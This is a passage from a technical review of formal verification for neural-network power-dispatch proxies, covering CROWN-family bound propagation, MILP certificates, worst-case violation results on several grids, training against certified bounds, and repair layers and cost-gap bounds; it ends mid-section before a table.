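CROWN computes an upper bound on the network's output by working backward from the last layer. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient in the output is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes the result in terms of the previous layer and repeats the step until only the inputs remain. The upper bound is now a linear function of the loads, which is maximized by setting each load to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. CROWN computes the bounds l and u the same way, treating each unit in turn as the output.

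In the faulty network, the first ReLU is always on and equals x. The third pushes the output up, and its upper line is 0.02x, which contributes 0.1x after multiplication by 5. The second pulls the output down, so it needs the lower line α(x − 0.6). Together these give

f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.6) + 0.1x = (1.1 − α)x + 0.6α.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1.1 − 0.4α.

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Here l = −0.6 and u = 0.4, so α is 0 and the ceiling is 1.1, no better than with intervals. Minimising the area works poorly in this case because the worst load is x = 1, where the line with slope 0 is 0.4 too low. The line with slope 1 is exact there, though it is far off at small loads. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that no slope between 0 and 1 gives a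 tighter line than the others over the whole range, and that tighter lines can lead to a looser bound on the output.

Any slope in that range gives a valid ceiling, so a computer can search for slopes that lower it. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this with α-CROWN, which adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps. Stopping early may leave the ceiling higher than necessary, but it is still valid. In the example, the ceiling 1.1 − 0.4α falls as α rises, so the steps lead to α = 1 and a ceiling of 0.7, the true maximum. This lowers the bound on the violation from 0.5 to 0.1.

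Linear programming also gave 0.7 for this network. On deeper networks, α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear program because it can also adjust the slopes used to compute l and u, while the linear program treats l and u as fixed. α-CROWN also runs well on GPUs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that one backward pass of bounds takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation. This has made it possible to include the bounds in training, as *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) did for grids of up to 793 buses.

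### Splitting cases with β-CROWN

If the ceiling is still too high with the best slopes, a verifier splits an unstable ReLU into its on and off cases. Suppose that α in the example had stayed at 0 and the verifier split the second ReLU. In the on case, where x ≥ 0.6, the second ReLU equals x − 0.6 and the output is at most 0.6 + 0.1x, so the ceiling is 0.7. In the off case, where x ≤ 0.6, the output is at most 1.1x. The ceiling would be 0.66 if CROWN applied the condition x ≤ 0.6, but it maximises over the original domain and returns 1.1 again.

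Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, restored the condition by means of a multiplier β ≥ 0. They add β times a quantity that cannot be negative in the case at hand, here 0.6 − x:

f(x) ≤ 1.1x + β(0.6 − x).

The right-hand side is a valid ceiling for every load up to 0.6 and any β. With β = 1.1, the x terms cancel and the ceiling is 0.66 for the whole case. The larger of the two ceilings is 0.7, so the split gives the exact answer.

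The multipliers also reveal cases that contain no inputs at all. If the second ReLU is off and the third is on, x must be both at most 0.6 and at least 0.98. CROWN alone would bound the output there by 6x − 4.9, which is 1.1 at x = 1, and no further splitting could remove that figure. With a multiplier for each condition, the ceiling becomes

6x − 4.9 + β₁(0.6 − x) + β₂(x − 0.98).

Setting β₁ = β₂ + 6 reduces this to −1.3 − 0.38β₂, which falls without limit as β₂ grows. No output can lie below every number, so the case must be empty. Xu and colleagues needed a linear programming solver to detect such cases, but with β-CROWN the verifier is complete without one. On 100 verification tasks for a small image classifier, Wang and colleagues report that it took 118 seconds on average and left 3% of tasks unfinished after an hour. A verifier that solved a linear program in every branch took 2,368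 seconds on average and left 36% unfinished.

Nellikkath and colleagues used the combined program to compute the bounds l and u for each ReLU in the dispatch network. They then gave these bounds and the worst inputs from the gradient search to Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver.

### Imbalance and overload on four grids

The four grids have between 199 and 1,485 loads. All the networks did well by the usual measure, with an average prediction error below 0.5% on test data. The table gives the violations after five hours of solving. "Dataset" is the worst case among the 10,000 samples, "search" is the result of gradient ascent, and "best found" is the largest violation known when the solver stopped.

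| Buses | Violation | Average | Dataset | Search | Best found | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Imbalance (% of maximum load) | 0.23 | 6.24 | 13.64 | 14.39 | 14.39 |
| 793 | Imbalance | 0.27 | 8.68 | 28.89 | 29.71 | 61.76 |
| 1,354 | Imbalance | 0.16 | 24.48 | 24.67 | 24.69 | 24.69 |
| 2,869 | Imbalance | 0.21 | 11.91 | 23.00 | 23.01 | 77.75 |
| 300 | Line overload (% of capacity) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
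| 793 | Line overload | 0.00 | 20.87 | 35.34 | 36.16 | 64.27 |
| 1,354 | Line overload | 0.18 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2,869 | Line overload | 0.19 | 17.02 | 41.64 | 42.45 | 123.54 |

On the 1,354-bus grid, the worst sampled imbalance was 24.48%, close to the proven maximum of 24.69%. On the 300-bus grid, the worst sample was less than half of the true worst case, which is 14.39%, or about 3,400 MW. The test results alone do not show which grid's worst sample is close to its true maximum. The averages also rank these two grids in the wrong order, since the 1,354-bus grid has the lower average imbalance and the higher worst case. On the 793-bus grid, the average overload rounds to zero, although some load pattern pushes a line more than a third above its capacity.

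The gradient search roughly doubled or tripled the worst imbalance found in the dataset on every grid except the 1,354-bus one, where there was little left to find. On the 300-bus grid, it reached about 95% of the true maximum.

Five hours of solving barely improved on the search's results for the 793-bus and 2,869-bus grids. This does not independently confirm that the search came close to the true worst case, because the solver started from points the search had supplied. For the 2,869-bus grid, the results show only that the worst imbalance lies between 23.01% and 77.75%. A network that switched every generator off at full load would be short by 100%, so the certified upper bound rules out little beyond complete failure.

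The worst-case line overload of zero on the 300-bus grid is fully certified, whereas Venzke and colleagues found 3,449.3 MW on a grid of the same size. The two groups trained different networks and treated imbalance differently. A certificate for one trained network does not apply to another, even on the same grid.

### How much the tighter bounds helped

To isolate the effect of the bounds, Nellikkath and colleagues ran the same MILP with l and u from three sources: interval arithmetic, the method of Venzke and colleagues (which solves a small MILP for each bound), and α,β-CROWN. They allowed the last two ten seconds per ReLU. The table shows the certified bounds after five hours.

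| Buses | Imbalance: intervals | MILP | α,β-CROWN | Overload: intervals | MILP | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 41.33 | 31.25 | 14.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 793 | 86.08 | 70.70 | 61.76 | 137.42 | 65.94 | 64.27 |
| 1,354 | 48.27 | 37.68 | 24.69 | 9.27 | 4.72 | 1.54 |
| 2,869 | 93.49 | 86.81 | 77.75 | 162.96 | 130.85 | 123.54 |

α,β-CROWN was the only method to find the exact worst-case imbalance on any of the grids. With interval bounds, the certified imbalance on the 300-bus grid was still almost three times the true value after five hours, so most of it came from the looseness of the bound. α,β-CROWN helped less on the two grids that stayed unsolved, and it barely beat the older method for overloads on the 793-bus grid. Adding cutting planes, extra constraints meant to tighten the relaxation, did not help and sometimes worsened the results on the larger grids.

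The paper's finishing times for line overloads on the 1,354-bus grid conflict with its bounds. It lists about 7,240 seconds for both older methods and 2,114 seconds for α,β-CROWN. But the older methods' bounds, 9.27% and 4.72%, are well above the true 1.54%, so those runs cannot have reached an exact answer. The bounds still favour α,β-CROWN, but its threefold speed-up is doubtful.

### Larger grids, small networks

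Nellikkath and colleagues describe their grids as an order of magnitude larger than those in earlier work. This is true of the largest grid they attempted, but the largest with an exact answer has 1,354 buses, about four and a half times the 300 buses reached in 2020. The networks hardly grew. Those for the first three grids had three hidden layers of 50 units, the same as in 2020, and the one for the 2,869-bus grid had three layers of 100. That last network has about 220,000 weights, far fewer than the 7.5 million parameters of the network Parker attacked on a 14-bus grid.

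A larger grid mostly adds inputs, outputs and linear constraints, which a solver handles well, while each additional unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. Clipping adds two ReLUs per generator, so the network for the 1,354-bus grid, which has 260 generators, has 520 clipping ReLUs and 150 in its hidden layers. But the total number of ReLUs does not predict the solving time. Computing the exact imbalance took 147 seconds on that grid and 7,595 seconds on the 300-bus grid, whose network has 264 ReLUs counted the same way. Many clipping ReLUs may be provably on or off and so add no cases, though the paper does not report how many.

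### Checking every limit at once

A grid has thousands of limits, and in the formulation of Nellikkath and colleagues each line has its own maximisation problem. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, had already found a way to combine many limits into one problem that α,β-CROWN can take directly. They first compute the margin for each limit, meaning the limit minus the network's output. All limits hold if the smallest margin is never negative, and a ReLU can pick out the smaller of two margins:

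min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

For margins of 5 and 3, this gives 5 − 2 = 3. Applying it to pairs of margins, then to pairs of the results, and so on, leaves the smallest margin. Four margins need three ReLUs, and 68 need 67. These ReLUs become extra layers at the end of the trained network, so the verifier checks a single network with one output.

Chevalier and colleagues tested this on a 300-bus grid with a network of 10 layers and 1,000 ReLUs, several times larger than those above. Each load could vary by up to 25% from its nominal value, and the verifier had to determine whether any of 68 generators could exceed its maximum. They repeated the test with all the maximums scaled to between 80% and 120% of their real values.

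A violation existed at every scale up to 110%, and α,β-CROWN found one in about 6 seconds, while Gurobi took 35 to 43 seconds. At 120%, α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that no violation was possible, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. The comparison somewhat favours α,β-CROWN because it ran on a powerful GPU, which Gurobi does not use, but hardware is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

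Together, the last two results show that the worst load pattern pushes a generator more than 10% but at most 20% above its real maximum. This range may be enough for an operator who can tolerate a known margin, and it is easier to establish than the exact worst case, which Nellikkath and colleagues spent up to five hours on.

Operators also require the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single line. This is harder to express as network layers, because the flows have to satisfy the grid's equations for every possible outage. Chevalier and colleagues proposed attaching a multiplier to each equation and limit, much as β-CROWN does for its splits. The method needs bounds on the additional grid variables, such as voltage angles. Bounds that are too narrow invalidate the proof, while bounds that are too wide slow convergence. They tested the method only on a four-bus grid and a network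 with four ReLUs, without any splitting. It certified the network at the two highest of the six line ratings and was inconclusive at the other four, although an exact solver showed that the network was safe at all six.

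## Alternating-current grids and training against the certified bound

The certificates described so far either rely on the linear DC model or cover only quantities that a network outputs directly. On a real AC grid, voltages and line flows depend on products of variables, which a MILP cannot represent exactly. Since 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Denmark have worked on this problem and the related one of training a network to lower its proven worst case.

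### Worst cases as a training target

The obvious way to reduce violations is to penalise them during training. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis did this for DC dispatch in 2021. Their penalty measures how far the network's answer is from satisfying the KKT conditions for an optimal dispatch. It needs no solved examples, so they could also apply it to 50,000 load patterns they had not solved.

The researchers then solved a MILP for each trained network to find its worst case. On the 118-bus grid, the penalty cut the worst generator violation from 572 to 209 MW and the worst line violation from 252 to 95 MW, but the average generator violation on test cases rose from 0.66 to 3.01 MW. An engineer choosing by that average would have picked the network trained without the penalty, even though its worst violations were more than twice as large. The trade-off arose partly because the researchers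 chose the penalty weights that gave the lowest worst-case generator violation.

A penalty of this kind acts only at sampled load patterns. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, put the worst case over all permitted loads into the training objective:

Λ₀ × (average error) + Λ_w × (worst generator violation over the whole domain),

where Λ₀ and Λ_w set the weight of each term. Training needs to know how this objective changes with the network's weights, and the binary variables of a MILP make that hard to compute. So at each step they solved the MILP, noted which ReLUs were on at the worst load pattern, and held them in that state. This leaves a linear program, which existing software can differentiate. The shortcut assumes that a small change in the weights doesn't switch any ReLU at the worst point. If the assumption fails, training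 takes a poor step, but the certificate is unaffected because the next MILP again lets every ReLU switch.

The table gives the worst generator violations in MW for networks that imitate AC-OPF. The middle column is for networks trained with a penalty on violations at the training points only.

| Buses | Ordinary training | Penalty at training points | Worst case in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
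| 39 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 57 | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| 118 | 8,679 | 9,069 | 4,659 |
| 162 | 13,342 | 13,141 | 10,305 |

Penalising violations at the training points hardly changed the worst-case violation, and increased it on the 118-bus grid. Including the worst case in the training objective reduced it on every grid, while the average prediction error stayed the same or fell slightly. The MILP results are exact, so these reductions are in the network's true worst case. Even so, the remaining worst-case violation on the 118-bus grid, 4,659 MW, is more than the grid's maximum load.

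Training with this method took one to two hours instead of three to five minutes, even though the networks had only 45 ReLUs and the researchers adjusted only the last layer's weights. A faster variant started from an already trained network and lowered its worst case by 20% to 30% in another 10 to 15 minutes. *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees* (2023) describes another approach, adapting the training data during training.

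The worst-case violation of zero for the 39-bus grid is guaranteed only for generator limits. These networks output the generator settings, so checking those settings against their limits does not involve the AC equations. Checking whether the resulting voltages and line flows stay within limits is much harder.

### Bounds that include the AC equations

In an earlier paper, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried to bound line flows on the 39-bus AC grid, but the solver did not finish within five hours. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) cite this failure in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* and turn to a simpler problem. Their networks approximate the AC equations rather than choose a dispatch. They take the voltages at all buses and predict the resulting powers and currents. The aim is to bound the largest prediction error.

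That error is a quadratic function of the voltages minus the network's piecewise linear function. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis make the quadratic terms linear by replacing each product xᵢxⱼ with a new variable Xᵢⱼ. They don't require Xᵢⱼ to equal xᵢxⱼ, only that the matrix of these variables be positive semidefinite, a condition that true products always meet. They relax the ReLUs' binary variables in a similar way. The result is a semidefinite program, which solvers handle well, but the upper bound it gives is very loose.

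Multiplying known inequalities tightens the bound. If a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, then ab ≥ 0, and expanding ab gives a new constraint on the variables Xᵢⱼ. The 14-bus problem has 398 linear constraints and therefore 398², or 158,404, such products, far too many to include. Sequential Targeted Tightening solves the problem, adds the products that the solution violates most, and solves again. In one 14-bus example, adding 32 products over four rounds led the solution to satisfy about 2,500 others that it had violated. Every round gives a valid upper bound that is no higher than the one before.

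The researchers gave the solver Gurobi the exact problem and the same amount of time as their new method. For active power, Gurobi's upper bound was on average 10 times as high as the new method's on the 14-bus grid, 2.2 times on the 118-bus grid and 949 times on the 200-bus grid. For reactive power on the 118-bus grid, Gurobi's bound was slightly tighter. The factor of 949 mainly reflects how little progress Gurobi had made, and doesn't show that the new bound is close to the true worst case. The paper does not compare either bound with errors observed in tests. In one 57-bus example where Gurobi found the exact answer, the new method came within 5% of it but took almost 100 times as long.

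These networks had a single hidden layer of 25 to 100 ReLUs, and the researchers expected much larger semidefinite programs to be impractical to solve.

### Predicting voltages instead of generator settings

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, which Bastien Giraud and colleagues released in October 2025 and later revised, returns to networks that choose a dispatch. Because of what its networks predict, the paper can bound violations of generator, voltage and line limits using bound propagation instead of semidefinite programming. It does so on grids of 57 to 793 buses.

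One of the two designs compared is a "power network", which takes the loads and outputs each generator's active power and voltage. An operator can set these quantities directly, but finding the voltages at other buses and the flows on the lines requires a power-flow program that solves the AC equations by repeated approximation. A verifier cannot pass bounds through this iterative procedure as it would through the layers of a neural network, so it can bound only the generator settings.

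A "voltage network" outputs the voltage at every bus, in a form that avoids sines and cosines. A voltage of size V and angle θ becomes a real part vʳ = V cos θ and an imaginary part vⁱ = V sin θ. Every other quantity then follows from a fixed formula:

- currents are weighted sums of the voltages, with weights that depend on the lines;
- the active power entering the grid at a bus is vʳiʳ + vⁱiⁱ, where iʳ and iⁱ are the two parts of the current there, and reactive power has a similar formula;
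- the size of a voltage or current is the square root of the sum of its two squared parts.

A verifier can treat these formulas as extra layers at the end of the neural network. Each check needs only part of that network, because the current on a line depends only on the voltages at its two ends.

For the 793-bus grid, the voltage network has to predict 1,586 voltage components, while the power network has 176 outputs. Without a power-flow calculation, the voltage network was about 60,000 times as fast as a conventional solver on that grid. The power network was about 140 times as fast as the solver.

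The certified bounds for the power networks cover generator limits but not line limits, and the test results show why this is not enough. The power networks never broke an active-power limit on any of the four grids. But on the 300-bus grid, the worst line violation in the tests was 1.20 for the ordinary power network, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary voltage network.

### Enclosing products and magnitudes

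Bound propagation passes straight lines through a network, so Giraud and colleagues needed linear bounds on the products and square roots. For products they used McCormick envelopes. Suppose x lies between x_L and x_U, and y between y_L and y_U. Then x − x_L and y − y_L are never negative, and neither is their product. Multiplying out gives

xy ≥ x_L·y + y_L·x − x_L·y_L.

The other combinations of bounds give one more lower limit and two upper limits, for example xy ≤ x_U·y + y_L·x − x_U·y_L. Sequential Targeted Tightening multiplies inequalities in the same way, but the envelope uses only the four products that come from the ranges of x and y.

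If x = t and y = 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1, the product t(1 − t) is at most 0.25. The ranges alone give a bound of 1, since each factor can be as large as 1. The envelope's two upper limits are t and 1 − t, and the smaller of them is at most 0.5, which is still twice the true maximum. Splitting the range at t = 0.5 and computing a new envelope for each half gives exactly 0.25.

The envelope's error is at most a quarter of the product of the widths of x's and y's ranges. If both ranges are ten times as wide, the error can be a hundred times as large. Loose bounds on voltages and currents can therefore lead to extremely loose bounds on power, and tightening them reduces the maximum error just as sharply.

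For the size of a voltage or current with parts a and b, the researchers used

max(|a|, |b|) + 0.414 × min(|a|, |b|)

as an upper bound, and the larger of max(|a|, |b|) and (|a| + |b|)/√2 as a lower bound. With parts 3 and 4, these give 5.24 and 4.95, and the true size is 5. The error never exceeds about 8%. That is small for a line current but large for a voltage, because a voltage of exactly 1.0 per unit can appear as 1.08, which would break an upper limit of 1.06. The approximation serves only to train the networks. For the final certificates, the researchers gave the nonlinear formulas to α,β-CROWN, which has its own method for enclosing them.

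### The penalty and the search for a ceiling

During training, CROWN computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U on each quantity over the whole input domain. If the quantity's limits are z_min and z_max, the penalty is the largest of

U − z_max, z_min − L and 0.

The training objective adds the penalties for generators, voltages and lines to the usual prediction error. Backpropagation can compute how the bounds change with the weights, so training can push the bounds inside the limits without solving a MILP. The revised version divides this training into three phases.

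The penalty adds far less training time than the 2022 method, which multiplied it by at least twelve. Training the 793-bus voltage network took 28.3 hours with the penalty and 19.9 hours without it. For the two smaller grids the difference was about 10 minutes, and for the power networks the penalty added almost no time.

After training, the researchers obtained an upper bound on the worst violation by running α,β-CROWN with a series of thresholds τ, chosen by binary search. Each step tests the midpoint of a range that should contain the worst violation, then keeps the lower half if α,β-CROWN proves that no violation exceeds the midpoint, or the upper half if it finds a counterexample.

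If the verifier times out at τ, the search has to try a higher threshold, so it raises the lower end to τ even though no input has produced a violation that large. The upper end is still a valid certified bound.

The search can converge on the smallest bound the verifier can prove, even when the true worst violation is much smaller. For the three-ReLU network with the rare fault, the true worst violation is 0.1, but interval arithmetic can prove only that it is at most 0.5. With this weak verifier and a starting range from 0 to 1, the search proves the claim for τ = 0.5, then fails at 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on. The range narrows toward 0.5, so a narrow final range does not mean that the search has located the worst violation precisely.

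Giraud and colleagues allowed 100 seconds for the 57-bus and 118-bus grids and 300 seconds for the 300-bus and 793-bus grids. Many searches for generator violations reached these limits before the bounds converged.

### Tested and certified violations on four grids

The next table gives active-power violations at generators for the voltage networks, as reported in the revised version. "Tested" is the largest violation in the test set, whose loads are correlated, while the certified domain allows every combination of loads from 60% to 100%. One per unit is 100 MW.

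| Buses | Tested: ordinary | Tested: with penalty | Certified: ordinary | Certified: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

On the 793-bus grid, the penalty lowered the certified bound by a factor of about 800 and left the worst tested violation almost unchanged. The ordinary network's bound of 3,820 per unit, or 382,000 MW, is valid but too high to be useful to an operator, at 29 times the grid's nominal load. With the penalty, the true worst case lies between 76 and 466 MW, a range an operator could plan for.

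The bounds on voltage and line violations also fell steeply. Each cell below lists the figure for ordinary training before the slash and the figure for training with the penalty after it.

| Buses | Voltage: tested | Voltage: certified | Lines: tested | Lines: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 3.44 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 10.96 / 0.00 |
| 118 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 1.32 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 8.25 / 0.61 |
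| 300 | 0.13 / 0.08 | 2.73 / 0.37 | 0.13 / 0.36 | 5.28 / 0.71 |
| 793 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 53.0 / 0.35 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 38.33 / 2.12 |

The revised version measures line violations on squared currents, so they are not percentages of a line's rating. Voltage violations are in per unit. The researchers acknowledge that a voltage violation of 0.35 is still large. On the 14-bus grid that Parker tested, falling 0.35 below the lower limit of 0.94 would mean a voltage of 0.59.

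The paper describes these constraints as "verified", which in most cases means only that the verifier produced a finite upper bound on the violation, not that the limits provably hold. The voltage networks have only one certified bound of zero, for line flows on the 57-bus grid, and the power networks have only one, for generator voltages on the 118-bus grid. The first version of the paper also reported zero voltage violations for the penalised voltage networks on the 57-bus and 118-bus grids, but the corresponding bounds in the revised version are 0.13 and 0.38. The networks differ between versions, so these results don't contradict each other, but they show that the training method doesn't reliably produce a bound of zero.

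The penalty targets the average over the whole grid, not the single worst limit, so individual bounds can still be large. For the 118-bus grid, the researchers report that over 70% of the generator bounds are below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, while the highest is 10.83%. The 10.83% is hard to reconcile with the certified 2.32 per unit (232 MW). If 232 MW were 10.83% of a generator's capacity, that generator could produce more than 2,100 MW, half the grid's entire load.

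### Safer behaviour or easier verification

A certified bound is the sum of two parts, the true worst case and the verifier's looseness. Training against the bound can reduce either one. A small network makes the difference visible:

h(x) = ReLU(x) + 100 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 100 ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

The last two terms always cancel, so the output equals x and never exceeds 1. But CROWN must bound one of the two units with an upper line and the other with a lower line, and these lines don't cancel. Even with the best slope, its upper bound on the output is 25.5. If training shrinks both weights of 100 to zero together, that bound drops to 1 and no output changes.

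The evidence suggests that most of the 3,820 comes from looseness in the bound. The researchers blame loose relaxations and the time limits, and describe "bound explosion" in the ordinary networks. A change between the paper's two versions also suggests this. For the ordinary 793-bus voltage network, the worst tested violation fell from 3.44 per unit in the first version to 0.75 in the revised one, while the certified bound rose from 86 to 3,820. The true worst case could have risen while the tests improved, but it is unlikely to have risen by a factor of 44.

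The formulas for current also amplify small errors. A line with very low reactance, such as 0.0002 per unit, multiplies voltage differences by 5,000. A voltage error of 0.01 then becomes a current error of about 50 per unit, according to the revised version. The same factor multiplies slack in the verifier's bounds on the voltages, so slack of less than 1 per unit in the voltage difference would be enough to produce a bound in the thousands on such a line.

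Giraud and colleagues also checked the bounds' tightness more directly by shrinking the input domain, as Venzke and colleagues had done. Cutting δ = 0.2 from both ends of every load's range leaves a single point at 80%, where running the network once gives the exact violation. A tight verifier's bound should approach that value as δ approaches 0.2. For the penalised power networks, the bound fell to at most 5% of its original value. For the penalised voltage networks, it stayed large even on very small domains, which the researchers attribute to the nonlinear formulas for power and current. Even the 4.66 per unit bound may therefore be well above the true worst case.

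The drop from 3,820 to 4.66 therefore does not prove that the network became safer, let alone measure by how much. A proof would need an observed violation by the ordinary network that exceeds the penalised network's certified bound. No violation in the two tables above is that large, on any grid. On the 793-bus grid, for example, the largest observed violation is 0.75, far below the bound of 4.66. On the 57-bus grid, every figure in the table would still be correct if the true worst case were 0.10 per unit for the ordinary network and 0.73 for the penalised one.

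The revised paper goes further and argues that low extra cost together with tighter bounds shows that the penalised networks have learned the permitted operating points more precisely, and have not merely moved their predictions away from the limits. The tests give little support for this, since the worst active-power violation rose on three of the four grids and fell only slightly on the fourth. The 2022 results support the claim indirectly, because training against the worst case lowered the real worst case, as calculated with a MILP. But those networks were much smaller, and because the MILP measured the real worst case, the improvement could not have come only from the networks becoming easier to verify.

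A gradient search on the ordinary networks could prove that the penalty lowered the true worst case. On the 118-bus grid, it would have to find a violation above 2.32 per unit, about twice the worst one in the tests. Failing to find one would leave the question open. Searches on DC dispatch networks have often found violations about twice as large as the worst sample. Searches also work on AC models. On the 14-bus grid, Parker found inputs where a network's prediction of reactive power was wrong by 3.4 per unit.

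### Predicted voltages and unserved loads

A voltage network's certificate applies to the voltages the network predicts. Those voltages imply a power at every bus, which should match the load that customers draw there. If it doesn't, the grid will settle at different voltages under the actual loads, and the flows on its lines will differ too.

Supply closely matched load on the 57-bus and 118-bus grids. On the 793-bus grid, the network trained without the penalty supplied 99.2% of the total active load, but the bus-by-bus match was only 89.5%, since the total lets surpluses at some buses offset shortfalls at others. Training with the penalty lowered the bus-by-bus match from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. On the 300-bus grid, the penalty slightly improved both figures.

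The certified results in the revised version do not bound this mismatch. The certificate of zero line violations on the 57-bus grid therefore guarantees only that no set of voltages the network predicts would overload a line. Extending the guarantee to the real flows would also require bounding the difference between the predicted voltages and those at which the grid settles.

Giraud and colleagues are less concerned about generator violations, because an operator can cut each setting back to its limit. But this changes the power supplied at the generator's bus, so the adjusted settings no longer match the predicted voltages used to compute the line bounds. For the power networks, the researchers plan to enclose the solution of the power-flow equations, which would give certified bounds on the voltages and flows for a given set of generator settings.

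## Cost and lost load when network outputs are repaired

Many proxies end with a repair layer, a fixed calculation that does more than cut each generator's setting back to its limit. It turns the network's raw output into a dispatch that meets every limit the layer enforces, so the worst violation of those limits is zero by construction. The network's errors then show up as extra cost, as customers without power, or as a large correction to its output. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes such proxies for grids of up to 30,000 buses.

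### Clamping, balancing and projection

Suppose generator A can produce up to 60 MW at $10 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and generator B up to 110 MW at $30. The load is 80 MW, and the network's raw output is 50 MW for A and −5 MW for B. Clamping limits each output to its generator's range, so B rises to 0 and total supply is 50 MW, 30 MW short of the load.

The power-balance layer that Van Hentenryck describes makes up the difference by raising each generator's output by the same fraction of its unused capacity. A has 10 MW unused and B has 110 MW, so covering the 30 MW shortfall takes a quarter of each, which gives 52.5 and 27.5 MW. Another layer from the same research group raises every generator by the same amount, stopping each one at its limit. A then reaches 60 MW and B 20 MW, which is the balanced dispatch closest to the clamped one. The first dispatch costs $1,350 an hour and the second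 $1,200, so the choice of repair affects the cost even when the network's output is the same.

Neither layer enforces line ratings. Instead, both proxies add a penalty to the cost when a line exceeds its rating, as US grid operators do in their dispatch models. A large "cost gap" can therefore consist mostly of penalties for line overloads.

Projection can enforce every limit by finding the permitted dispatch closest to the network's output, but solving this optimisation problem for each input can use up much of the time the proxy was meant to save. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) uses a method that takes less computation but needs one point known to lie strictly within the limits. It draws a line from that point to the network's output and repeatedly tests the midpoint, keeping the half with one permitted end and one forbidden end.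 The result is always permitted, though seldom the closest such point. Repair can fail on transmission grids modelled with the full AC equations. The restoration step in *UNION* (2026) may stop before reaching a permitted point, because it can't find an acceptable next step or runs out of iterations.

Methods that return permitted dispatches can differ widely in cost. Van Hentenryck compares two such methods on six grids of 300 to 30,000 buses. The average cost was 0.2% to 1.3% above the optimum with proportional balancing, and 32% to 53% above it with a method that maps the network's output into the permitted region through a nonconvex formula.

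### The worst cost gap as a single maximisation

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, computed the worst cost gap of repaired proxies. Let c(x, f(x)) be the cost of the proxy's dispatch at loads x, and Φ(x) the lowest cost of any permitted dispatch. The worst optimality gap is the largest value of

c(x, f(x)) − Φ(x)

over the input domain. This is a two-level problem, because Φ(x) is itself the result of an optimisation. Venzke and colleagues in 2020, and Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis a year later, handled the inner problem with KKT conditions, which need an extra binary variable for each limit.

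Chen and colleagues leave those conditions out. Their solver can pick any permitted dispatch y, and it maximises

c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y)

over x and y together. In the two-generator example, suppose the proxy's dispatch costs $1,350. If y has both generators at 40 MW, it costs $1,600 and the difference is −$250. The largest difference comes from the cheapest y, with A at 60 MW and B at 20 MW, and equals the true gap of $150.

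The one-level and two-level problems have the same maximum. The solver can choose the cheapest dispatch as y, so the one-level maximum is at least as high as the two-level one. At the one-level maximum, y must be the cheapest dispatch for its loads, because replacing it with a cheaper one would increase the difference. The difference is therefore the proxy's real gap at those loads, so the one-level maximum is no higher than the two-level one.

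The argument works because the cost of y enters with a minus sign. It does not carry over to the distance between the predicted and the optimal dispatch, which Venzke and colleagues also bounded. Maximising that distance with y left free would give a permitted dispatch far from the prediction, regardless of its cost.

On the 1,354-bus grid, the one-level form cut the number of binary variables from 7,281 to 1,353, counted after the solver's automatic simplifications. On the 57-bus grid, it made almost no difference (69 and 64). The proof does not assume a convex inner problem, so the method extends to problems with yes-or-no decisions, for which KKT conditions do not characterise the optimum.

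### A gradient search with an estimated optimal cost

Gurobi was again poor at finding bad loads, so Chen and colleagues added a gradient search. Each step requires the gradient of Φ with respect to the loads, and computing it exactly would mean solving a dispatch problem each time.

Their estimate relies on Φ being convex in the loads for DC-OPF. For a convex function, a tangent at any point stays below the function everywhere. Solving one dispatch problem gives both the cost at that point and the slope, because the multipliers on the constraints show how much the cost rises with each load. The estimate is the highest of the tangents from N solved cases x₁ to x_N:

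Φ̂(x) = maxᵢ [Φ(xᵢ) + λᵢ·(x − xᵢ)],

where λᵢ holds the slopes at xᵢ.

In the two-generator example, the optimal cost in dollars for a load of x MW is 10x up to 60 MW and 30x − 1,200 above that. The tangent at 40 MW is 10x, which gives $800 at 80 MW, where the true cost is $1,200. Adding the tangent at any load above 60 MW makes the estimate exact. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 solved cases. Because Φ̂ never exceeds the optimal cost, the estimated gap is never smaller than the real gap, which can be found with one exact solve at the final loads.

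### Worst cost gaps on grids of 57 to 1,354 buses

In the input domain, all loads scale together by up to u in either direction, and each load can vary by a further 5% of its reference value. This domain is much narrower than one where every load varies independently between 60% and 100%. The table gives worst cost gaps in thousands of dollars, averaged over five runs, with a six-hour limit.

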